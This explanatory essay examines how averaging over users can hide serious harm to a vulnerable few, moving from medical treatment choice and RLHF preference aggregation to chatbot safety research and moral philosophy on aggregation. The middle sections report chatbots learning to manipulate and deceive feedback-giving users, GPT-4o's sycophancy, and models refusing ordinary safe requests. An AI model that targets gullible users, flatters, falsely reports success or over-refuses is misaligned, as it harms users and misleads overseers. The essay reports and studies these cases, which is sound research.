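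The bail example shows that a weight that is absurd in one setting can be reasonable in another. It is weaker evidence that judges need to consider counterfactuals, because detention is bad for people whether or not it leads to a rearrest, and a judge could simply count that harm against setting bail. On these figures, release would be the better choice if the harm were more than 1/42 of the value of avoiding a rearrest. Independence is also a much less natural assumption for one person's behaviour than for two spins of a cylinder. People who would stay out of trouble after release would probably do so on bail too, so bail might cause very few rearrests.

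### Treatments that rank in a circle

In Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example, counting winners and losers ranks three options in a circle. This raises a different worry, because someone with circular preferences can become a *money pump*, paying a little for each switch and ending up with the original option but less money.

Giving harm more weight can stop the circle, but only by stopping patients from changing treatment. Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics, or from strong antibiotics to weak ones, helps between half and two thirds of patients and harms the rest. A doctor who counts each harm more than twice as much as each benefit would refuse both switches. Switching from weak antibiotics to no treatment helps between two thirds and five sixths, so a doctor who counts each harm more than five times as much would refuse that too, and would keep patients on whichever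 option they started with.

The harm-penalised utility gives each treatment a single score, so it avoids the circle if the baseline stays the same. It can still rank the options strangely. Sawant and Stensrud score outcomes from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects, and all three options average 3.5 on this scale. If the baseline is no treatment, even a tiny penalty on harm makes leaving patients untreated the best option, although it is the only one under which anyone dies within the year.

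A scale on which death is much worse than the other outcomes could avoid this. On another of their scales, death scores 0, the three forms of tuberculosis score 3 to 5, and the two kinds of cure score 9 and 10. The averages are then 4.2 for no treatment, 6 for strong antibiotics and 5 for weak ones. A small penalty would no longer be enough to make no treatment the highest-scoring option.

### What coherence settles

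Koch and colleagues reject the charge that giving harm extra weight is irrational. They start from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It says that people who meet four conditions choose as if they were maximising the average of some utility:

- They can compare any two prospects.
- Their preferences don't run in a circle.
- If they prefer A to B, they also prefer a gamble on A to the same gamble on B, when the other possible result is identical.
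- A small enough change in the probabilities doesn't reverse a strict preference.

Giving extra weight to harm can violate these conditions if we record only that a patient died. But we could instead distinguish a patient who died and would have lived without the drug from one who would have died anyway. The theorem doesn't limit what an outcome can be, so it also applies to these fuller descriptions. Koch and colleagues conclude that someone can consistently maximise an average that gives causing a death more weight than failing to prevent one.

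Their answer to the tuberculosis circle is similar. Choosing strong antibiotics when the alternative is no treatment differs from choosing them when the alternative is weak antibiotics, so valuing the two choices differently is not a contradiction. This removes the logical problem but not the practical one, because a hospital that compares treatments two at a time could still keep switching between them.

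The hospital could avoid that by scoring all three treatments together, which always gives a consistent ranking. But the ranking of two treatments may then depend on a third that nobody takes. Koch and colleagues construct a case in which one option always succeeds and another succeeds half the time. Under the utility they choose, the first ranks above the second if a third option succeeds a quarter of the time, but below it if the third succeeds three quarters of the time.

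Koch and colleagues also identify where the two sides disagree. Suppose we add a fifth condition, that what would have happened otherwise doesn't matter if the action and its actual results are the same. Counterfactual utility then reduces to the ordinary kind that Dawid and Senn recommend. Someone who thinks a death from treatment is worse if the patient would otherwise have lived has to reject this condition. The theorem can't settle whether to accept it, because that is the moral question the two sides were arguing about.

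Coherence is also a low standard. A person could coherently prefer the six-chamber gun, or count a man's death twice as much as a woman's. The theorem shows that people can give harm extra weight without contradicting themselves, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to agree with them.

It also doesn't show developers how much harm they are causing. Koch and Imai proved in earlier work that experiments can always determine the average of a counterfactual utility only if that utility is a sum of separate scores for each potential outcome. When there are two options, a utility of this kind always leads to the same recommendations as some ordinary utility. An extra weight on harm doesn't fit this form, because it depends on how the same person would fare under both options. To use such a weight, a developer generally needs additional data (such as Mueller and Pearl's survey), an untestable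 assumption, or a worst-case estimate, which may be too loose to favour either option.

Koch and colleagues leave the choice of weight to the decision-maker's preferences, ethics and legal duties. For an AI recommendation, it matters a great deal who the decision-maker is. A man who would much rather die of his disease than of a drug can give harm from the drug a weight of 3 and accept the lower chance of survival. A developer who builds the same weight into a system chooses for every man who uses it, including those who would have wanted the drug.

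## What happens when chatbots are trained and judged on the average user?

Developers of general-purpose chatbots seldom decide how much weight to give harm, because they seldom measure anyone's wellbeing. They mostly measure approval, such as which of two answers a person prefers or whether a user clicks thumbs-up. These ratings come from many people, and training turns them into a single score for each answer. A person who would be badly hurt by an answer has no more influence on that score than a person who would find it slightly annoying.

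### From many ratings to one reward

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and record which one each person prefers. They then train a second model, the *reward model*, to give every answer a score that predicts these choices. The standard formula is

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

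where u is the score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1.1 predicts that 75% of people will choose the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

The formula leaves out who made each choice. If 90 raters out of 100 prefer one answer, the reward model learns the same scores as it would from a single rater who chose that answer nine times out of ten. The other 10 may have had a good reason to disagree, but the formula treats their choices as noise.

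*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information *hidden context* and proves that training without it leads the reward model to rank answers by their *Borda count*, a long-established voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred when people compare it with each of the other answers.

Suppose three types of user ask the exercise assistant how to get fit, and each prefers whichever answer would do them more good.

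| Type of user | Share of users | Hard programme | Gentle programme | "See a doctor first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit and keen | 60% | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Healthy but busy | 30% | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Heart condition | 10% | −10 | 0 | +1 |
| **Average wellbeing** | | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| **Borda count** | | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The gentle programme has the best average. But 60% of users prefer the hard programme to the gentle one, and 90% prefer it to seeing a doctor. Its Borda count is therefore 0.75, the highest of the three, and the chatbot learns to recommend it. The Borda counts would be the same if each heart patient lost 1,000 units instead of 10, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers, not by how much.

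This is worse than the earlier examples, in which raising the average meant harming some individuals. Vaccinating every child with Dengvaxia harmed some of them but prevented far more illness than it caused. Here the heart patients lose 10 units each and the average is also lower, at 0.5 instead of a possible 1.2, so nobody can defend the harm by pointing to the average.

The result also depends on which other answers the developers include. Suppose they add three useless, off-topic replies that heart patients would still prefer to the hard programme. The gentle programme then wins, with a Borda count of 0.86 against 0.84. Busy users could get the same result by lying. If they claimed to like the hard programme least of the original three answers, its count would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in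 this way.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention it less often. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who can't afford college without the grant.

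The theorem assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often. If people disagree about every answer to about the same extent, the reward model generally ranks the answers correctly, in order of their average benefit. The danger comes from answers like the hard programme, which divide people much more than the alternatives do. No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the right order. Asking people to score each answer on a scale would work in principle, if their scores were honest and comparable. But this would give more influence to people with intense preferences, and according to the paper, catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

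Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree and avoid answers whose range extends very low. They tested it on a dataset in which raters judged helpfulness in half the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half, without labelling which was which. On pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. A cautious version of the new model, which judged answers by the low end of their range, did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

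The test involved a conflict between two instructions to raters, so it doesn't show how well the method would protect a minority of users. The wider range of scores also can't show how much those users would lose, since it still comes from comparisons. (Training for the worst-served group instead of for everyone is another option, but developers then need to know who is in it.)

### Targeting the users who reward it

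Raters are usually paid strangers, and the chatbot has no information about them. Users reveal a lot about themselves, and companies can collect their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks for free. In the exercise example, knowing more about people made it possible to protect those with heart conditions, but when a chatbot is trained to win approval, the same knowledge can make things worse.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. The researchers had the model talk to simulated users, which were also language models, and repeatedly retrained it on the users' positive and negative feedback. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who said they were tempted by drugs, theft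 or violence. Some users gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The background notes for these users suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes for the rest described independent people who made their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller percentages. The chatbot could also distinguish these users by other differences in the background notes, even when the notes didn't say they were gullible.

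The 2% of users here can have much more influence than the 10% in the Borda example because the chatbot can tell them apart from other users. If it had to give everyone the same reply, encouraging drug use would please 2% of users and displease the rest, so training would discourage it. A chatbot that recognises the 2% can please both groups by encouraging drug use only among the 2%. This is the CATE rule from earlier, applied to approval instead of wellbeing. A developer who looked only at average feedback would see it rise.

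Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in one setting it replaced an obvious harm with a subtler one. When its ticket-booking tool failed, the chatbot trained without the filter learned to tell users that the booking had worked, while the one trained with the filter learned to talk them out of the trip.

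Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem. When 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model scored the same as before training because the tests did not include the cues that triggered the bad advice. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

All the users were simulated, and the 2% were designed to be easy to exploit, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, not how often it does. Williams and colleagues say that a trial with real users would be costly and might be unethical. They cite a separate study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real raters in lower-stakes tasks. Five months after the Williams paper came out, OpenAI released a model to hundreds of millions of people after training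 it partly on users' clicks.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By April 27, the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

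The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed the model's memory and how recent its information was. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI says that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran *offline evaluations*, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and *A/B tests*, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their clicks, preferences and usage with other users'. The results of both generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and released it anyway, and now says that was the wrong decision.

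The company says that its testers did not explicitly flag flattery. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times, says that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. According to the article, managers released it anyway because its users came back more often.

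On either account, the A/B test measured what the company intended. It compared average approval between two groups, and the new version scored higher. The test could not show whether people were better off, because someone who enjoys having a delusion confirmed counts as a satisfied user.

An A/B test can also miss harm to a small group even when those people complain. Suppose a company gives the new version to 100,000 users and the old one to another 100,000, and about half of each group gives good feedback. Chance alone typically moves the difference between the two approval rates by about 0.2 percentage points. If 0.15% of users are in crisis, about 150 of them get the new version. Even if it turned all of them from satisfied to dissatisfied, the approval rate would drop by only 0.15 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

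OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B tests look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, also conceded that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

### How many people are at risk

For much of 2025, OpenAI didn't know how many of its users were in distress. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

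That October, it published its first estimates, which are still the most recent available, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of them into numbers of people, using the then-current figure of 800 million weekly users. By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The last column shows how many people the same percentages would represent now.

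| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Some people are counted in more than one row, so the total at a billion users would be between 1.5 million and 3.7 million. The percentages may have changed since 2025, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly affect estimates of something so rare.

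These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harms, because many would have been in crisis without it, and some may be better off for having something to talk to. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a review in *JMIR Mental Health* that links emotional relationships with chatbots to worsening symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm, but also reports possible benefits, such as less loneliness in the short term. Nobody can calculate the net effect without a baseline.

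A chatbot could reply perfectly to 99.85% of its users and still fail the 1.5 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning.

OpenAI reports progress with these users. It estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the share of replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the type of conversation. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous one. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use. The clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which were good enough.

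### Scoring one answer for different people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) looks more directly for what averages miss by scoring the same answer once for a generic user and again for a particular one. The questions, about health and money, were based on what people ask on Reddit, and the answers came from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice made up profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might be chronically ill, in debt and isolated. Another model, o3, scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, with and without seeing the profile.

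Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). The same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. If a fifth of users were highly vulnerable and the rest averaged 5.5, the overall mean would be 5. The score for a generic user could therefore be accurate on average but two points too high for the people most likely to get hurt.

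Users can partly solve this problem by saying more about themselves. Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five facts from each user's profile to the question, such as income or debts. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still a point below the score the judge gave without the profile. Choosing the facts that professionals thought most relevant worked no better than choosing the ones users said they would mention, mainly because the two lists were nearly the same.

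The researchers did not check o3's scores against human experts' scores, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But o3 did not give lower scores every time it saw a profile. For users with low vulnerability, scores stayed about the same or rose. For those with medium vulnerability, they fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on money questions. The two-point drop for highly vulnerable users appeared with all three chatbots and on both topics.

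Having more information about a user can make a chatbot less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tests chatbots that remember past conversations and warns that a harmless personal history can make a harmful request look legitimate.

Newer tests use whole conversations instead of single answers. In August 2026 the independent evaluator Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released since May 2024. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled when the signs were less clear, such as when a user asked for a story or role-play about suicide. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research that found chatbots are good at recognising distress but frequently fail to direct people to help.

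In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models on hundreds of helpful and harmful behaviours. The best and worst models differed by 16 percentage points on being helpful and 39 points on avoiding harm. A buyer who compared the models only on helpfulness would miss most of the difference between them. The rankings also changed with the user's age, so the best model for adults may not be the best for teenagers.

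### What safeguards cost everyone else

Protecting a few users usually makes the chatbot less useful to others. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, In, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models on requests that are harmless from most people but risky from someone with a particular medical condition or criminal record, such as an order for beer from a pregnant user. They gave each model the request and the user's profile, then counted how often the model refused at-risk users and how often it helped ordinary ones.

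| Model | Refused at-risk users | Helped ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 17% | 62% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused at-risk users far more often than GPT-4o-mini did, but it also refused 30% of ordinary users whose requests were safe. Gemma 2 did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with both groups, so a better model can sometimes help both without trading one off against the other.

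The test counts only refusals as safe, which is often too crude. In one of its examples, a person with depression wants to buy ingredients for a margarita. Refusing might protect that person, but it might also be insulting. If a chatbot refused whenever someone mentioned a diagnosis, people would learn to hide their diagnoses, and the chatbot would have less information to use in protecting them.

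In real use, a chatbot has to guess who is at risk, and when a condition is rare, most of the people it flags will not be. Suppose 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It catches 1,350 people at risk and misses 150, but it also flags about 10,000 who are not at risk, so almost nine in ten of its warnings are false. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

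How much the false alarms matter depends on what the chatbot does next. Adding a helpline number to a reply briefly irritates 10,000 people, but ending the conversation or calling the police could seriously harm some of them.

### One reply for everyone who might have sent the message

A chatbot can't choose a reply for one stranger alone, because it would say much the same to anyone who sent the same words in the same context. Its reply is therefore a recommendation policy, in which the recorded characteristics X are the conversation so far. Anthropic applies this idea in its constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them.

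Suppose 10,000 people ask how much of a common sleeping pill is dangerous. Of these, 9,900 are either curious or are patients and carers being careful, and 100 are thinking of harming themselves. The chatbot can answer plainly, answer more cautiously and add a helpline number, or refuse. The figures below are invented.

| Reply | Effect on each of the 9,900 | Effect on each of the 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
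| Plain answer | +1 | −50 | 4,900 |
| Cautious answer with a helpline number | +0.9 | −10 | 7,910 |
| Refusal | 0 | −5 | −500 |

A model designed around only the typical sender would give the plain answer, because 99% of senders are slightly better off with it. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons would also favor that answer if most of the raters resembled the 9,900. Considering all the senders leads to the cautious answer, because it includes how much the 100 stand to lose.

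The exercise corrects the flaw in the Borda count, but adding up the effects is still a form of averaging. The cautious answer has the higher total because it benefits the other 9,900 so much, even though the 100 would lose only half as much if the chatbot refused. The result also depends on the model's guess about who sends such messages. If 1,500 of the 10,000 senders were at risk instead of 100, the totals would be almost equal, at −7,350 for the cautious answer and −7,500 for refusal.

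OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, shares some of these aims, and OpenAI says it revised the document in 2025 to make several of them more explicit. Among these are that the model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress and should pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. These instructions concern what the model can learn about the individual user, whereas Anthropic's exercise is a way of choosing a response when the model can't tell users apart. A chatbot can use both approaches, since each sign it detects narrows the range of people who might have sent the message.

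Better detection doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose the chatbot learns to spot 80 of the 100 people at risk and wrongly flags 99 of the others. It could then give the cautious answer to those it flags and the plain answer to everyone else. The total would rise from 7,910 to about 8,090, so a developer who cared only about the average would make the change. The 20 people at risk whom the chatbot misses would each lose 50 units instead of 10, while 9,801 people would each gain a tenth of a unit by being spared a warning they didn't need.

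## Can many people's gains justify one person's serious loss?

A developer who decides by the total of everyone's gains and losses will adopt the sleeping-pill detector, even though a few people lose heavily so that thousands can each gain a little. Philosophers call this reasoning *interpersonal aggregation*, combining different people's gains and losses to decide what to do. Utilitarians, who think we should produce the greatest total wellbeing, aggregate all gains and losses. Their critics think some losses are so serious that no number of small gains to other people could make up for them.

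### The case for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi published the most influential argument for adding up in 1955. It has three premises:

- **Expected utility for each person.** Each person's preferences between risky prospects meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions described earlier, so each person chooses as if maximising the average of some utility.
- **Expected utility for society.** The preferences of a planner who chooses for everyone meet the same conditions.
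- **Pareto.** If a prospect is better for someone and worse for nobody, the planner prefers it. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner.

Harsanyi proved that such a planner must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility and a₁ is the weight on it. If the planner is also impartial, and we can compare one person's utility with another's, the weights are equal and the best option is the one with the greatest total. Enough tiny benefits can then outweigh even a death, as Rüger (2020) points out in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi's original version used only the indifference part of the Pareto principle. On its own, that part allows some people's weights to be zero or negative.

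A small example shows why the proof works. Suppose a coin toss will give either Ann or Bob 2 units of utility and the other nothing. Each has an expected utility of 1, so each is indifferent between the toss and getting 1 unit for certain. By Pareto, the planner is indifferent too. The planner also values the toss at the average of its two possible results, and an impartial planner thinks those results are equally good, so each result is as good as the toss. One person having 2 and the other nothing must therefore be as good as both having 1, which means that only the total matters to the planner.

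The numbers in this argument measure people's attitudes to gambles. If exercise is worth +2 to a healthy person and −10 to a heart patient, someone who didn't know which they were would accept advice to exercise if their chance of being the heart patient was below one in six. The economist Amartya Sen objected that such numbers may not measure how well people's lives go, since a cautious person and a bold one could assign different numbers to the same illness but suffer equally from it. If so, Harsanyi's proof that we should add up these numbers doesn't show that we should add up wellbeing.

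The proof also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem to an AI agent that acts for several people, and notes that the theorem fails if they disagree about them. By contrast, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto premise still lead to something close to a sum, so allowing them does little to help a critic.

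Harsanyi had already published a second argument in 1953. Applied to the exercise assistant, it involves an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 users. The observer's expected utility is the average gain, which is 0.8 with the advice and zero without it, so a rational observer would choose the advice. In general, the observer chooses the policy with the highest average utility. The Swiss refugee trial's argument about a refugee who doesn't know their own circumstances has a similar form.

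### Separate lives

*One-by-One* (Steuwer, 2020) describes a parent who can cure a child's painful disability by moving to the city. If the same child would lose friends and the countryside, the parent can weigh the long-term benefit against the short-term loss. If a healthy sibling would bear those losses instead, the decision is harder, because the child who loses gets nothing in return. Steuwer traces this objection to Richard Price, who complained in 1758 that seeking the greatest happiness ignores the difference between one being who experiences both happiness and misery and a society in which some are miserable so that others can be happy.

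John Rawls made the objection famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he argued that utilitarians take a rule that suits one person's choices and apply it to a whole society, ignoring that people are separate. Robert Nozick added in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that such a sacrifice harms some people to benefit others, because there is no larger social being that accepts the loss for its own later good.

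Utilitarians can reply that they already accept this. As Steuwer concedes, arguments for utilitarianism don't usually involve treating humanity as a single super-person, and Harsanyi's proof doesn't. An objector therefore needs to reject one of the proof's premises.

Rawls rejects both expected utility for society and the equal chances in Harsanyi's second argument. In his version, people choose the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", with no basis for assigning probabilities to who they will be, so they choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible. Someone who chose the exercise policy this way would refuse the advice, because the worst outcome is −10 with it and zero without it. Harsanyi replied that anyone who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street.

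Nozick rejects the same premise for another reason. He holds that people have rights, and that a planner's ranking of outcomes doesn't determine what anyone may do to them.

John Taurek went further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save one stranger or five others from death, since none of the five would lose more than the one. This is hard to fit into any ranking of outcomes. Suppose saving the one were exactly as good as saving the five, and also exactly as good as saving the five and a sixth. Saving six would then be no better than saving five, although it is better for the sixth person and worse for nobody. To keep Pareto, Taurek has to reject one of the conditions in expected utility for society, that the planner can always compare two outcomes.

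In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is working in the transmitter room of a television station when equipment falls on his arm. Jones is getting extremely painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without stopping the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones now, however many millions are watching. On his view, *contractualism*, an act is permissible only if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject, so we compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and no viewer's is nearly as strong. The example doesn't depend on ignoring numbers when losses are equal.

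### Fair chances and equal results

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond argued against using expected utility to judge choices for society. Suppose Ann and Bob need the same drug and there is only one dose. If giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, Harsanyi's planner must think tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

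Rüger doubts that a chance is something we can share out fairly, since a chance of getting a good can't be used as the good itself can. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, the loser gets none of it. And if tossing a coin made the result fairer, we would seem to have a reason to toss again every time someone lost.

People who care about how others actually fare, not just about their chances, have more reason to reject Pareto. In a case similar to one Rüger discusses from Roger Myerson, a coin toss would give one of two people 2.1 units and the other nothing, while a safe option would give each of them 1. The toss gives each person an expected 1.05 units, so Pareto requires the planner to choose it. Many people would still choose the safe option to avoid the inequality. Rüger thinks this is the most promising way for critics to resist adding up, but it means overriding what everyone affected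 would rationally choose for themselves.

Scanlon's example can lead to the same conflict. Suppose everyone, including Jones, had the same tiny chance of being trapped, and all would have accepted that chance to see the match uninterrupted. Pareto then requires the planner to leave the broadcast on. A contractualist who would still free Jones must reject Pareto. A contractualist who judges by people's prospects can leave him there, but will usually agree with Diamond about the coin toss and so reject expected utility for society.

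### Counting only the claims that come close

Comparing complaints one at a time also has an unattractive result, since it means saving one person from death instead of a million people from paraplegia. *Limited aggregation* is an attempt to avoid both extremes by allowing many smaller claims to outweigh a larger one only if each is close enough to it in strength.

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) gives the best-known version, called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to be helped, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is *relevant* if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We then add up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and ignore the rest.

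It is hard to decide which claims are close enough. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test based on how much people are permitted to favour themselves. Someone who could either prevent their own paraplegia or save a stranger's life may prevent the paraplegia, so paraplegia is relevant to death. A headache is not relevant to death, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

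Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving a life but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% thought neither could, and only 4% gave the utilitarian answer that both could. Voorhoeve says the sample is unrepresentative, but it suggests that limited aggregation appeals to more people than the few philosophers who defend it in print.

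Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems treat minor ailments while people are still dying of treatable ones. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes become serious, and that people may be willing to pay more for a health system that also covers them. The two kinds of treatment did compete directly in Oregon's 1990 plan for its Medicaid programme. Officials ranked capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis because capping was more cost-effective, and the public was outraged.

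### From headaches to a death

Alastair Norcross has an argument that threatens any view on which headaches can't outweigh a death. Rüger's version runs as follows:

1. We should save a billion people from a one-in-a-million risk of death before we save one person from certain death, because this should prevent about 1,000 deaths.
2. Each of the billion would rather run that risk than have a headache, as people show when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. We should therefore prevent their headaches before we remove the risk.
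3. So we should prevent a billion headaches before we save one person from death.

Each step seems reasonable, but most people in the survey rejected the conclusion. Some philosophers deny that the steps together lead to it. Rüger sees no good reason to deny this here and recommends rejecting the second step, which relies on the Pareto principle. A planner who rejects that step would remove the risk and leave a billion people with headaches, although each of them would have preferred to take the risk and be rid of the headache. A planner who applied this consistently would also keep people from driving to the pharmacy.

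Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) reply in *Quantifying Harm* that people treat the familiar risk of driving as if it were zero, but exaggerate an unfamiliar one, such as poisonous gas drifting over a city. Norcross illustrated the first two steps with different stories, so people may have judged two quite different risks. This plausibly explains why the steps seem compelling, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong, because a risk of one in a million is the same size in both stories. Someone who treated it the same way each time would still have to give up one of the judgements.

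### Merging the wards

Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation faces a dilemma. Hart (2024) restates it using an example about hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. In the example, two cases of paraplegia matter as much as one death, two lost limbs as much as one case of paraplegia, and two lost fingers as much as one lost limb. A lost finger is relevant to a lost limb or to paraplegia, but not to a death.

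Suppose we can help only one of two wards. The first has a dying man, and the second has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. We save the man. Then 100 people who will each lose a limb join the first ward, and five such people join the second. On some versions of limited aggregation, the five limbs outweigh the death and the 1,000 fingers outweigh the 100 limbs, so we would now help the second ward, even though the first gained twenty times as many new patients. Hart calls this result devastating.

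Versions that avoid it run into a different problem. Taken separately, five limbs outweigh one death, and 1,000 fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia. But suppose the hospital merges the wards, so that we have to choose between these two groups:

| | Death | Paraplegia | Lost limb | Lost finger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged ward 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged ward 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1,000 |

Ward 2 contains both of the groups that won the separate comparisons. But the choice between the wards is also the earlier case of one death against 1,000 fingers, with 100 cases of paraplegia added to one side and five less serious injuries added to the other. Anyone who wants to avoid the earlier absurdity must therefore save ward 1, which contains the two groups that lost.

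Hart argues that no version of limited aggregation can avoid this. If we pair the groups differently, preventing one death takes priority over saving 1,000 fingers, and preventing 100 cases of paraplegia takes priority over saving five limbs, so both groups with priority are now in ward 1. Once the groups are merged into wards, saving either ward reverses both decisions from one of the two pairings.

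He accepts the reversal because he thinks claims affect each other, much as a football team can beat eleven individually better players when its members work well together. Hart suggests matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. Before the merger, we could compare the five limbs only with the death. Afterwards we can compare them with the paraplegia, which outweighs them, so nothing is left to outweigh the death. Rüger instead accepts a reversal like the one Hart calls devastating. Once someone with a comparable claim joins the other side, the dying man no longer has far more at stake than everyone he competes with, so the numbers count again.

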